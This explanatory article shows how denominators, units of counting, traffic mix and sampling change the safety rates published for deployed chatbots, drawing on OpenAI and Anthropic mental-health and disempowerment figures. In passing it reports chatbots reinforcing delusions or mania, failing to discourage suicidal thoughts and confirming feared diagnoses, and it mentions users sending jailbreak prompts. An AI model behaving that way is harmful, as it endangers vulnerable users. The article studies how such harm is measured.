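# How denominators, traffic mix and units of counting change the safety rates reported for deployed AI systems

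## What a safety rate for a deployed AI system measures

A safety rate measures how often an AI system behaves harmfully once the public is using it, so a lower rate is better. To compute one, a developer divides the number of events labelled harmful in a stated period by a measure of use. The result might be the number of harmful responses per million messages, or the percentage of users affected in a week. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants compute these rates from their own traffic, and some publish them.

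A safety rate can fall by half while the number of harmful events rises. Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million conversations in a month and 1,000 of them are harmful, a rate of 10 per 100,000. A year later, it handles 30 million in a month and 1,500 are harmful, a rate of 5 per 100,000. The operator can truthfully report that the rate has halved, even though the number of harmful conversations has risen by half. The model may have improved while it gained users. Or it may behave exactly as before, and the 20 million extra conversations may mostly be requests for help with spreadsheets, which seldom lead to harm. Telling these explanations apart requires a closer look at the numerator and denominator.

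### Numerator, denominator and exposure

The numerator is the number of harmful events, conversations or people. It depends on how harm is defined, and published definitions differ in kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They counted conversations with the *potential* to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, because it is seldom clear from a transcript whether the distortion took place. The numerators in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) include users and messages with possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. The number of such signs is weak evidence about the model, even when it changes, because users would still show them if ChatGPT answered every such message perfectly.

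The denominator is the total number of messages, conversations, users or agent runs (tasks that an AI system carries through, often over many steps). Without a denominator, it is hard to compare a large service with a small one. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a chapter of an open textbook, illustrates this with influenza. A reader can't compare 1,000 cases in Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City at a glance, because the two places differ so much in size.

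The unit of analysis is whatever the analyst counts once, and the choice of unit can change the result considerably. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in around 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. Epidemiologists call a ratio a proportion when its numerator is a subset of its denominator. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson from an epidemiology course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the example that apples divided by all fruit is a proportion, but apples divided by oranges is not. By the same definition, harmful conversations divided by all conversations is a proportion, while harmful messages per user is not and could in principle exceed one.

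The choice of denominator rests on the idea of exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the opportunity for harm to occur. The paper argues that raw incident counts mix together how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely a system is used, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. Dividing by use is meant to remove the effect of how widely the system is used, but it works only as well as the denominator tracks exposure. For example, a conversation about a sorting algorithm adds one to the conversation count but gives a chatbot almost no opportunity to encourage self-harm.

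Epidemiologists have the same difficulty in deciding whom to count in a denominator. *Measures of Risk* recommends that a rate of new ovarian cancers include only women in its denominator, and ideally only women who still have their ovaries, although it describes the second restriction as usually impractical. It also gives the example of a company picnic where 99 people ate potato salad and 30 of them fell ill, a rate of 30.3%. Adding the guests who didn't eat the salad to the denominator would lower the rate without reducing the number of people who fell ill.

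To make such choices explicit, Mengesha and colleagues write every monitoring question in a fixed form that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable risk event and a timeframe. In their example, the subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The denominator therefore includes only conversations in which a user seeks this support, and excludes others, such as those about sorting algorithms.

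### Prevalence, incidence and the time window

A safety rate may measure prevalence, which is the share of users affected by a harm in a period, or incidence, which is the number of new harmful events per amount of use. Epidemiologists make nearly the same distinction. *Measures of Risk* defines prevalence as including all current cases, old and new, and incidence as including only new ones.

In a hypothetical month, 1,000 users each hold 100 conversations. Four of them have one harmful conversation each, and a fifth has sixteen. Prevalence is 5 users in 1,000, or 0.5%. Incidence is 20 harmful conversations in 100,000. If the developer fixes a recurring problem and the fifth user's harmful conversations drop from sixteen to one, incidence falls by three quarters to 5 per 100,000, but prevalence stays at 0.5%.

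Prevalence also depends on the time window, the period over which users are counted. Suppose 0.1% of a fixed group of users have a harmful conversation in any given week. The prevalence over four weeks is still 0.1% if the same people are affected every week, but 0.4% if different people are affected each week. A developer who moves from weekly to four-weekly reporting could therefore publish a figure up to four times as high with no change in the system or its users. Incidence per conversation does not depend on the window if behaviour and traffic stay the same, because a longer window increases the numerator and denominator in the same proportion.

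### The aggregate rate as a weighted average

People use a large AI service for very different things, and some uses are riskier than others. A stratum is a kind of use, a product or a user group for which an analyst computes a separate rate. The traffic mix is the share of total use that comes from each stratum. The aggregate rate is the rate over all traffic.

Stratum rates and the aggregate rate are tied together by simple arithmetic. Let stratum *i* contain Nᵢ conversations, of which Hᵢ are harmful, and let N be the total number of conversations. The rate within the stratum is rᵢ = Hᵢ / Nᵢ, and its share of traffic is wᵢ = Nᵢ / N. Multiplying the two gives Hᵢ / N, the stratum's harmful conversations as a fraction of all traffic. Adding up over the strata gives the aggregate rate R:

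R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

This identity holds for any data in which every conversation falls into exactly one stratum. The aggregate rate is the average of the stratum rates rᵢ, weighted by traffic, so it can change when any rᵢ or the weights change.

An invented service with two strata, consumer chat and coding, makes this concrete. Its traffic in month 1 looks like this:

| Stratum | Conversations | Share of traffic | Harmful per 100,000 | Harmful conversations |
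|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 80 million | 80% | 50 | 40,000 |
| Coding | 20 million | 20% | 1 | 200 |
| All traffic | 100 million | 100% | 40.2 | 40,200 |

The identity gives the same aggregate as the direct count: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1 = 40.2 per 100,000. This is a weighted average of two very different rates, 50 per 100,000 for consumer conversations and 1 per 100,000 for coding conversations, and it describes neither group. Consumer chat makes up 80% of the traffic but produces 99.5% of the harmful conversations. Halving the coding rate would therefore lower the aggregate only from 40.2 to 40.1, while a 10% cut in the consumer rate would lower it to 36.2. A different traffic mix in month 2 would change the aggregate even if both stratum rates stayed the same.

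Real traffic has the same uneven structure. Sharma and colleagues sorted their Claude conversations by subject and computed the share of each group with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, their term for distorting the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% each for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all interactions. By the identity, it contributed less than 0.4 percentage points to the average (0.4 × 1%), while a subject with a rate of 8% would contribute 0.4 points with only 5% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low average partly to technical subjects being both common and low in risk.

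An average like this also doesn't show how many conversations are affected. Using a much stricter numerator that counts only severe belief distortion, Sharma and colleagues report a rate of 0.076% of conversations. They calculate that this would be about 76,000 conversations a day, assuming a daily total of 100 million.

No staff could read that many transcripts, so the labels behind a safety rate usually come from an automated classifier. In the Claude study, one language model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one graded the rest for severity. Every such rate is a rate of *labelled* events, and a different labelling method may give a different rate for the same conversations. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from several chatbots, the share of conversations with toxic user content ranged from 6.8% to 9.7% depending on the detection method. The worked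 examples here take the labels as given and hold the classifier fixed.

### Safety performance indicators

Developers and outside reviewers may want to use a safety rate to argue, for instance, that a chatbot is safe enough to stay on the market. Engineers of self-driving vehicles have worked out what this requires. Their standard UL 4600 covers autonomous products, and its third edition extended the scope to trucking, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *2023 in Review* (2025). The standard requires manufacturers to maintain safety performance indicators, which are quantities they track, mainly after release, to check whether the assumptions of a safety argument still hold.

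ANSI/UL 4600 defines a safety performance indicator as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case", as quoted by Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The same wording appears in Koopman and Kane (2021), *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. They thought the standard's earlier description, performance metrics specifically related to safety, was too general. Their example is a camera that misses 1% of what it should detect. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives, so the percentage becomes an indicator only when it is tied to a threshold and a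 claim.

When the metric crosses the threshold, the associated claim is false and the engineers have to repair the argument or the system. Ratiu and colleagues point out that the claim may still be false when the metric does not cross the threshold, because an indicator does not catch every way a claim can fail.

A safety threshold stated as a rate determines which denominator to use. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. One such incident in a single car does not refute the safety case. Engineers have to compare the whole fleet's incidents with the total distance the fleet has driven before they can tell whether this was the one incident in the budget or part of a trend.

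For an AI service with mixed traffic, the choice of denominator is less obvious, and it can determine whether a safety claim holds. Suppose the operator of the invented service sets a threshold of 45 harmful conversations per 100,000. In month 1, the rate is 40.2 across all conversations, which is within the threshold, but 50 across consumer conversations, which exceeds it. If the operator's safety case makes a commitment to consumers but its indicator divides by all traffic, the operator would not see the violation.

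Even the claim about all conversations depends on the traffic mix. If coding had been 5% of traffic instead of 20%, the same behaviour in both strata would have produced 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1 = 47.55 per 100,000, and the indicator would have shown a violation. The environment in which the operator argued that the service was safe therefore includes who uses it and for what. An operator can treat the mix as a separate assumption with its own indicator, for example one that shows a violation whenever the consumer share leaves the range from 75% to 85%. If the share stays in that range and the stratum rates stay at their month 1 values, the aggregate must lie between 37.75 and 42.65. A reading outside those limits would then mean that behaviour within a stratum, or its labelling, had changed.

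Such checks need running counts of all conversations and of harmful ones, by stratum. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists agreement on trusted data pipelines for live safety indicators among the things frontier AI developers still need to keep a safety case current at scale.

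## Counting by message, conversation or user

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It gave every estimate in two units, as a percentage of the users active in a given week and as a percentage of messages:

| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
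| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit ideation or intent) |

Each user percentage is several times the message percentage beside it. Someone who sends one worrying message and 49 ordinary ones in a week counts as an affected user, but 98% of that person's messages count as harmless in the message rate.

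The two suicide figures also have different numerators. A person who hints at suicidal thoughts without stating a plan or intention adds to the message figure but not to the user figure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* merged the two when it described the users with explicit planning or intent as "accounting for 0.05% of messages". Some of those messages come from people outside the 0.15% of users. The article also added the three user percentages to get nearly three million people a week, but the true total is lower because, as OpenAI notes, some users show more than one type of risk.

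A looser definition can greatly raise a rate. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which 0.21% were about mental health when the definition required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental-health content counted. Both figures came from the same conversations and classifier. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's suicide figures how much of the gap between 0.15% and 0.05% comes from the unit and how much from the definition.

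OpenAI does not appear to have replaced these estimates. In September 2026, NPR (2026) still relied on them when it wrote that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. Later that month, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a set of synthetic test conversations on mental health, 28.3% of them emergencies. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports a warning from the benchmark's developers that its mix of topics does not match how often those topics come up in ChatGPT. Even a new estimate might not show whether the problem has grown, because OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that its methods would change and that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

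### Converting between messages and users

With one more number, the average number of messages per user, a reader can connect the two columns. Multiplying the message rate by messages per user gives the flagged messages per user, averaged over everybody. Dividing by the user rate then gives the average among affected users only:

flagged messages per affected user = message rate × messages per user ÷ user rate

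Gizmodo reports about 18 billion messages a week, and its figure of 560,000 people for 0.07% of users implies 800 million weekly users, or an average of 22.5 messages each. For psychosis or mania, the formula gives 0.0001 × 22.5 ÷ 0.0007, or about 3.2 flagged messages per affected user. For emotional reliance, it gives 0.0003 × 22.5 ÷ 0.0015 = 4.5. The suicide figures would give 7.5, but the message definition is broader than the user definition, so 7.5 is only an upper limit on the average for users with explicit planning or intent.

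These results are rough because OpenAI rounds to the nearest hundredth of a percent, so 0.01% could stand for anything between 0.005% and 0.015%. With rounding, the average could be from 1.5 to 5.2 flagged messages per affected user for psychosis or mania, and from 3.6 to 5.4 for emotional reliance. The ranges overlap, so the published figures are too imprecise to show that emotional reliance takes up more messages per person. All these averages would also double if OpenAI's percentages refer to users' messages and ChatGPT's replies together, while the 18 billion covers only what users send.

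The figures do show that flagged messages come from relatively few people. Suppose every message had the same 0.01% chance of carrying a flag, whoever sent it. The share of users with at least one flagged message in a week would then be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^22.5 ≈ 0.22%

OpenAI's estimate is 0.07% of users, about a third of the 0.22% expected if flags fell on messages at random. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a message rate of 0.005% would give 0.11%. Uneven use doesn't explain it either. If 1% of users sent half of all messages, random flags would still reach about 0.22% of users, because even someone who sent a thousand messages a week would rarely get two flags. For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives 0.67% of users, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%.

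An average of 3.2 flagged messages per affected user doesn't show how those messages are distributed. All affected users might have about three, or 80% might have one and the other 20% twelve (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.2). A developer deciding whether to intervene after a single message or after a pattern of messages would want to know the distribution, which can't be worked out from either published rate.

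Classifier errors can affect message rates and user rates very differently. OpenAI says that for conditions this rare, it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. False flags may fall on almost anyone, while real signs cluster in a few people. If a fifth of the messages flagged for psychosis or mania (0.002% of all messages) were false and fell at random, they would reach about 0.002% × 22.5 = 0.045% of users. If one flag were enough to count someone as affected, false flags would make up a fifth of the message rate but nearly two thirds of the user rate. OpenAI's post does not explain how it gets from flagged messages to affected users, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

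Rates per conversation also need converting before they can be compared with rates per user. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reported that one in 1,300 Claude conversations led to reality distortion, but Sharma and colleagues had measured severe potential to distort beliefs, which they found in 0.076% of conversations. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is a share of weekly users. If Claude's users averaged five conversations a week, and each affected user had one affected conversation, the Claude rate would be 0.38% of weekly users. The definitions also differ, so the near match between the published figures is a coincidence.

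### Changes that move one rate and not the other

If every ChatGPT user sent twice as many messages, and all the extra ones were harmless questions about cooking, the weekly total would rise from 18 billion to 36 billion. The number of messages flagged for psychosis or mania would stay at 1.8 million, so the share of messages flagged would halve, from 0.01% to 0.005%. The share of users flagged would stay at 0.07%, because the same 560,000 people would be sending the flagged messages.

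Suppose people send twice as many messages and the extra ones are as risky as the old ones. The message rate doesn't change, but the user rate can rise because each person has more chances to get a flag. If flags occurred at random, the user rate would rise from 0.22% to 0.45%. It wouldn't rise at all if the extra flags all went to people who already had one.

The number of messages per conversation can change quickly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that the average number of user messages per conversation with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot rose by about half between April and September 2024. If each reply had carried the same small, independent risk of harm throughout, the share of conversations with a harmful reply would also have risen by about half, with no change in the chatbot. An analyst who looked only at that share might have attributed the rise to a model update.

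The length of the counting window also affects user rates. In a fixed group of users, as in the earlier example, a longer window can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. In a real service, a longer window can lower the rate because the group changes. Hicke and Tomlinson found that most people used Bing Copilot on only a few days and a small number used it on many. A longer window therefore includes occasional users who are missing from most single weeks. Suppose a service has 100,000 active users in a week and 150,000 over four weeks, and the same 70 heavy users are the only ones affected each week. The weekly rate is 0.07% and the four-weekly rate is 0.047%, so switching from weekly to four-weekly reporting would look like an improvement of a third.

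### Long conversations and sampling by turn

Testers often grade each reply separately, which can understate a user's chance of encountering a failure in a long conversation. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If a conversation has 40 replies and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Without independence, the same 99% rate could mean that anywhere from 1% to 40% of such conversations contain a failure. The figure is 1% if every reply fails in the affected conversations, and 40% if no conversation has more than one failure.

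Other testers count whole conversations. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. It reported in August 2026 that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, or roughly ten chatbot replies. If failures were independent, a model that failed in 1% of replies would fail at least once in about 10% of conversations of that length. The Transluce and OpenAI tests measure different behaviours, but a reader comparing "99% of responses" with "10% of conversations" could easily think one model was much worse, when both figures might describe the same model.

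Once conversations vary in length, the way that a reviewer draws a sample matters too. Call one user message and the reply to it a turn. Suppose a service has 100 conversations, of which 90 have 2 turns and 10 have 82 turns. That makes 180 turns in short conversations and 820 in long ones, or 1,000 in all. Five of the long conversations contain one harmful reply each, and nothing else is harmful. Four sensible-looking reviews of this traffic would give these results on average:

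| What the reviewer draws | What the reviewer grades | Share found harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The whole conversation | 5% |
| Turns, from all 1,000 | The turn alone | 0.5% |
| Turns, from all 1,000 | The whole conversation around the turn | 41% |
| One turn from each conversation | The turn alone | 0.06% |

The estimate of 41% arises because 82% of the turns belong to long conversations, and half of the long conversations contain a harmful reply. A long conversation is 41 times as likely to be sampled as a short one. The reviewer can correct for this by weighting each draw by one divided by the number of turns in its conversation, which brings the estimate back to 5%. The estimate of 0.06% is too low because the reviewer picks only one of the 82 turns in each long conversation and nearly always misses the harmful one.

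Real conversations vary enough in length for this to matter. In *ShareChat*, whose conversations come from links that users made public, the median length is 2 turns but the mean is 4.62. The longer half of the conversations therefore contains at least 78% of the turns and would supply at least that share of a representative sample of turns. The same paper reports a mean of only 1.61 turns for WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, where message and conversation rates will usually be closer.

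*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports rates of hostile, coercive or toxic user messages by both turn and conversation. The data are 777,453 English conversations from a public demo and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. At least one of two detectors flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. Conversations had about 1.9 turns on average, so each flagged conversation had an average of about 1.4 flagged turns. The two rates are close mainly because the conversations are short.

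In the same data, a moderation classifier flagged 4.03% of first turns and 3.25% of later ones. People who come to attack or trick a model often start with their first message. If conversations on such a site got longer while users behaved the same way at each stage, the rate per turn would fall toward 3.25%, because later turns would make up more of the total.

Sampling by user introduces a different imbalance. Hicke and Tomlinson took two samples of Bing Copilot traffic from the same six months. The first contained about 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from each day, which averaged 4.6 messages, counting both sides. The second contained all conversations from roughly equal numbers of users at every level of activity, from one active day to fifty or more, and these averaged 6.0 messages. Heavy users are rare, but the second sample deliberately includes many of them, and they write more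 per conversation. That sample is good for comparing light and heavy users, but an unweighted harm rate from it would not reflect Copilot's actual mix of users.

An analyst can calculate different rates from the same sample by pooling all replies or giving each person equal weight. If one person has 1 harmful reply in 100 and another has 1 in 2, the pooled rate is 2 in 102, or about 2%, while the average of their individual rates is 25.5%. The pooled rate better reflects how likely a randomly chosen reply is to be harmful, and the average better reflects the rate a randomly chosen person experiences.

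### Confidence intervals for clustered messages

Analysts usually grade a sample and report a margin of error. The standard formula for that margin assumes that messages are independent, but several messages from one person in crisis partly repeat the same information.

The correction is called the design effect. Suppose a sample contains *m* messages from each user, and each message has a label with variance σ². If the labels are independent, the variance of a user's total is mσ². If they are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of messages adds a covariance of ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the labels of two messages from the same user. The total variance becomes

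mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when messages from the same user are unrelated (ρ = 0), and *m* when they always carry the same label (ρ = 1). When ρ = 1, a thousand messages from ten people give no more information than ten messages, one from each person. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

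OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the design effect. Suppose an analyst picks about 44,000 users at random and grades all their messages for one week, a million in total. At a rate of 0.01%, about 100 messages carry a flag for psychosis or mania. Treating the messages as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 120. But if each affected user has 3.2 flagged messages out of 22.5, the correlation between a user's messages, ρ, is about 0.10. The design effect is then 1 + 21.5 × 0.10, or about 3.2, and the interval widens to about 65 to 135. For rare labels, the design effect nearly equals the number of flagged messages per affected user when that number is the same for every affected user.

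Uneven clusters widen the interval further. If 80% of affected users have one flagged message and 20% have twelve, the average is still 3.2, but the design effect is about 9 and the interval runs from about 40 to 160. A drop in the count from 100 one month to 70 the next would be statistically significant under the ordinary formula, but with either design effect it could easily be chance.

Such correlation is likely in chatbot traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Bing Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, and that differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. In the Chatbot Arena data, Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of flagged turns repeated an earlier flagged turn word for word. Their detector for jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules, fired 6,403 times on only 2,199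 distinct texts. They note that their intervals for individual categories do not account for this repetition. Correcting for it would hardly change the interval for their headline figure of 4.96%, because the sample is so large. The published interval runs from 4.92% to 4.99%, and even a design effect of 10 would widen it only to about 4.85% to 5.07%. The correction matters much more for rare harms and for samples small enough to check by hand.

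How much clustering matters also depends on how the analyst draws the sample. A million messages picked at random from ChatGPT's 18 billion would rarely include two from the same ordinary user, so *m* would be close to 1 and the ordinary formula would work. But grading isolated messages removes context that a reviewer may need to recognise the harm.

The same issue arises in A/B tests, in which a developer randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of a model and compares the results. If the metric is harmful messages divided by all messages, the developer assigns users but counts messages. This is a ratio metric, because both the top and the bottom of the fraction vary from user to user. Let H be a user's harmful messages, M the same user's total messages, and R the ratio of their averages. For *n* users in one arm of the test, a standard approximation to the variance of R is

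[Var(H) − 2R × Cov(H, M) + R² × Var(M)] ÷ (n × M̄²)

where M̄ is the average number of messages per user. All the variances and covariances are between users, so the formula takes account of clustering automatically. The developer can get much the same answer by resampling whole users many times and recomputing R each time. Resampling individual messages would bring back the original error.

The ratio of harmful messages to all messages can mislead even when its margin of error is correct. Suppose each arm of an experiment has 100,000 users and 200 harmful messages, but people like the new version more and send 2.5 million messages instead of 2 million. The harm rate falls from 10 to 8 per 100,000 messages, though the new version hasn't prevented any harmful messages. Dividing by assigned users gives 2 harmful messages per 1,000 users in both arms. Random assignment fixes the number of users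 in advance, so the new version can't change that denominator by encouraging people to chat more. To find out whether the harm reaches more people, the developer can also measure the share of assigned users affected.

### Harm spread over many messages

All of these calculations assume that individual harmful messages can be identified. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, argues that this assumption often fails for harm to mental health. Over days or weeks, some chatbot users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. They may sleep less, withdraw from other people and use the chatbot compulsively, even when it writes nothing overtly unsafe. A classifier that grades each message separately could therefore flag none of the messages in such an exchange.

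Morrin proposes the whole dialogue as the basic unit of evaluation, with a record of how it changes from turn to turn. The record would include whether the chatbot confirms a delusion, how certain the user becomes, and when the chatbot first suggests help and whether it keeps doing so. Many tests are too short to capture these changes. Newer multi-turn tests often stop after five turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. Conversation length also affects how the chatbot responds. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation went on, while the October version was more stable. The August version's failure rate per reply would therefore have depended on how long the test conversations were.

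Morrin suggests borrowing a measure from medical outcome studies to estimate how many turns typically pass before the first high-risk sign. This can distinguish between models with the same rate per conversation. Suppose two models each show such a sign in 10% of 40-turn test conversations, one usually around turn 5 and the other around turn 35. In a service where most conversations end before turn 10, the first model would show the sign in far more conversations.

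A single conversation may still be too small a unit if the drift continues across several. Morrin describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT and over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A message count could include him thousands of times, and a weekly user count would include him once for each week he wrote about these subjects, but neither would record his death.

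Transcripts also give an incomplete picture of users' states of mind, since people in very different states can use similar language and, as Morrin points out, the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. The article calls for measurements of users themselves, such as how certain they feel, whether they still consider evidence against their beliefs, and how they sleep that night. It also proposes that clinicians collect reports of suspected cases, with transcripts that patients agree to donate and links to health records where possible. These reports would make the numerator much more reliable. The denominator would be harder to establish, because people who agree to donate transcripts may differ from those who don't. The article presents a research agenda and reported cases but doesn't estimate how common such harm is.

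Surveying users is a cheaper way to count by person. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that how they approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. The question is unsettled, because Morrin cites surveys in which greater chatbot use may be linked to worse mental health, and none of these associations can establish causation. But if how people use AI matters more than how much they use it, dividing by messages or hours adjusts for the less important factor.

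Average usage figures can also hide the people most likely to be at risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for over three hours straight. One such session is at least twelve times as long as the average teenager's daily use. In a rate per weekly user, a teenager who chats for that long adds one to the denominator, the same as a teenager who asks a single homework question.

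### Deciding who counts as one user

To calculate a rate per user, an analyst must know which conversations belong to the same person. Bing Copilot identifies users by account logins and cookies. WildChat has no accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson treated each hashed IP address (an internet address converted into a code that hides the original) as a user. They removed addresses with more than 161 conversations and addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, which suggested a shared network.

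These rules removed only 3,099 addresses (0.17%), but those addresses held 677,000 conversations (21%). The removed addresses averaged about 218 conversations each, and the remaining 1.8 million averaged 1.4. Removing them barely changes the denominator of a user rate but cuts the denominator of a conversation rate by about a fifth. If harm was especially common or rare at those addresses, the conversation rate could shift considerably.

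Counting each address as one user can merge several people into one or split one person into several. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are affected, so the true rate is 1%. If groups of ten share an address, there are only 100 apparent users, and the apparent rate is 10% if the affected people are all in different groups. If everyone uses one address at home and another at work, there are 2,000 apparent users, and the apparent rate is 0.5% if the harmful conversations happen only at home. Splitting also makes harm look less concentrated, because someone with several flagged conversations can appear as several people with one each.

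Some apparent users in WildChat are not people having conversations but sources of large batches of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. These batches cause spikes in the daily number of conversations later in the data. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of them by excluding data from September 2024 onward from their main analysis. They still advise caution about WildChat results for individual users, because an IP address identifies a person much less reliably than a login does.

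## How added low-risk traffic lowers a rate

A safety rate can also change because a service takes on traffic that seldom leads to harm. The invented service with consumer chat and coding shows this in its simplest form. In month 1, it handled 80 million consumer conversations and 20 million coding conversations. In month 2, coding grows to 120 million conversations and nothing else changes:

| Stratum | Conversations | Share of traffic | Harmful per 100,000 | Harmful conversations |
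|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 80 million | 40% | 50 | 40,000 |
| Coding | 120 million | 60% | 1 | 1,200 |
| All traffic | 200 million | 100% | 20.6 | 41,200 |

The aggregate rate falls from 40.2 to 20.6 per 100,000, while the number of harmful conversations rises from 40,200 to 41,200. This is dilution, in which added low-risk traffic lowers the aggregate rate without preventing any harmful events.

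The size of the effect follows from the weighted average. If a service has N conversations at an aggregate rate R and adds *n* conversations at a rate *r*, the aggregate changes by

n ÷ (N + n) × (r − R)

In the example, the new conversations make up half of the total, so the change is 0.5 × (1 − 40.2) = −19.6 per 100,000. The aggregate rate falls whenever *r* is below R, even if some of the added conversations are harmful. Adding 100 million conversations at 30 harmful per 100,000 would add 30,000 harmful conversations and still lower the aggregate rate from 40.2 to 35.1.

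Dilution also makes a fixed threshold less sensitive. With the earlier threshold of 45 per 100,000 across all traffic, the consumer chat rate in month 1 could rise from 50 to 56 before the aggregate reached the limit (0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 1 = 45). With the same threshold in month 2, the consumer chat rate could more than double, from 50 to 111, before the operator got a warning (0.4 × 111 + 0.6 × 1 = 45).

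### Where the added traffic comes from

Low-risk traffic can come from existing users who do more, from new users or from new products, and each affects the published rates differently.

Existing users tend to send more messages over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If the extra messages were all harmless, like the cooking questions in the earlier example, the message rate for these users would fall by a third and the user rate wouldn't change.

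New users can also lower the rate per user. OpenAI's rate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania meant about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion. If that figure is weekly and none of the additional 200 million users showed such signs, the rate would drop to 0.056%, but the same 560,000 people would be affected.

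But new users may not be low-risk. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. If personal conversations are riskier on average, new users could raise a harm rate.

New products can increase the denominator very quickly, especially when software sends the requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a piece of work into many small calls to Claude's API, the interface that lets other programs use Claude. The Economic Index labels these calls as distinct tasks. Suppose the 20 million coding conversations in month 1 all move to such an agent and each becomes six calls. The logs would then contain 120 million coding records, as in month 2, although programmers had asked for no more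 work. If the same 200 pieces of coding work went wrong, with one harmful call in each, the aggregate rate would fall to 20.1 per 100,000 while the number of harmful records stayed at 40,200.

A new feature in an existing product can also lower a rate. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and by August it reported that requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. These requests probably add little to the number of messages that express suicidal intent, so they would lower the rate of such messages. They could also raise the rate of a different harm, such as sexualised pictures of real people. Whether traffic is low-risk therefore depends on the harm being measured.

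### Dilution in Anthropic's disempowerment study

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues gives enough detail to estimate how much a real published rate depends on low-risk traffic. The conversations date from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened them and removed those with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers didn't think a model should empower such users.

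Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a user who fears a rare disease because of generic symptoms. The potential to distort beliefs is severe if Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats, and none if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends a doctor.

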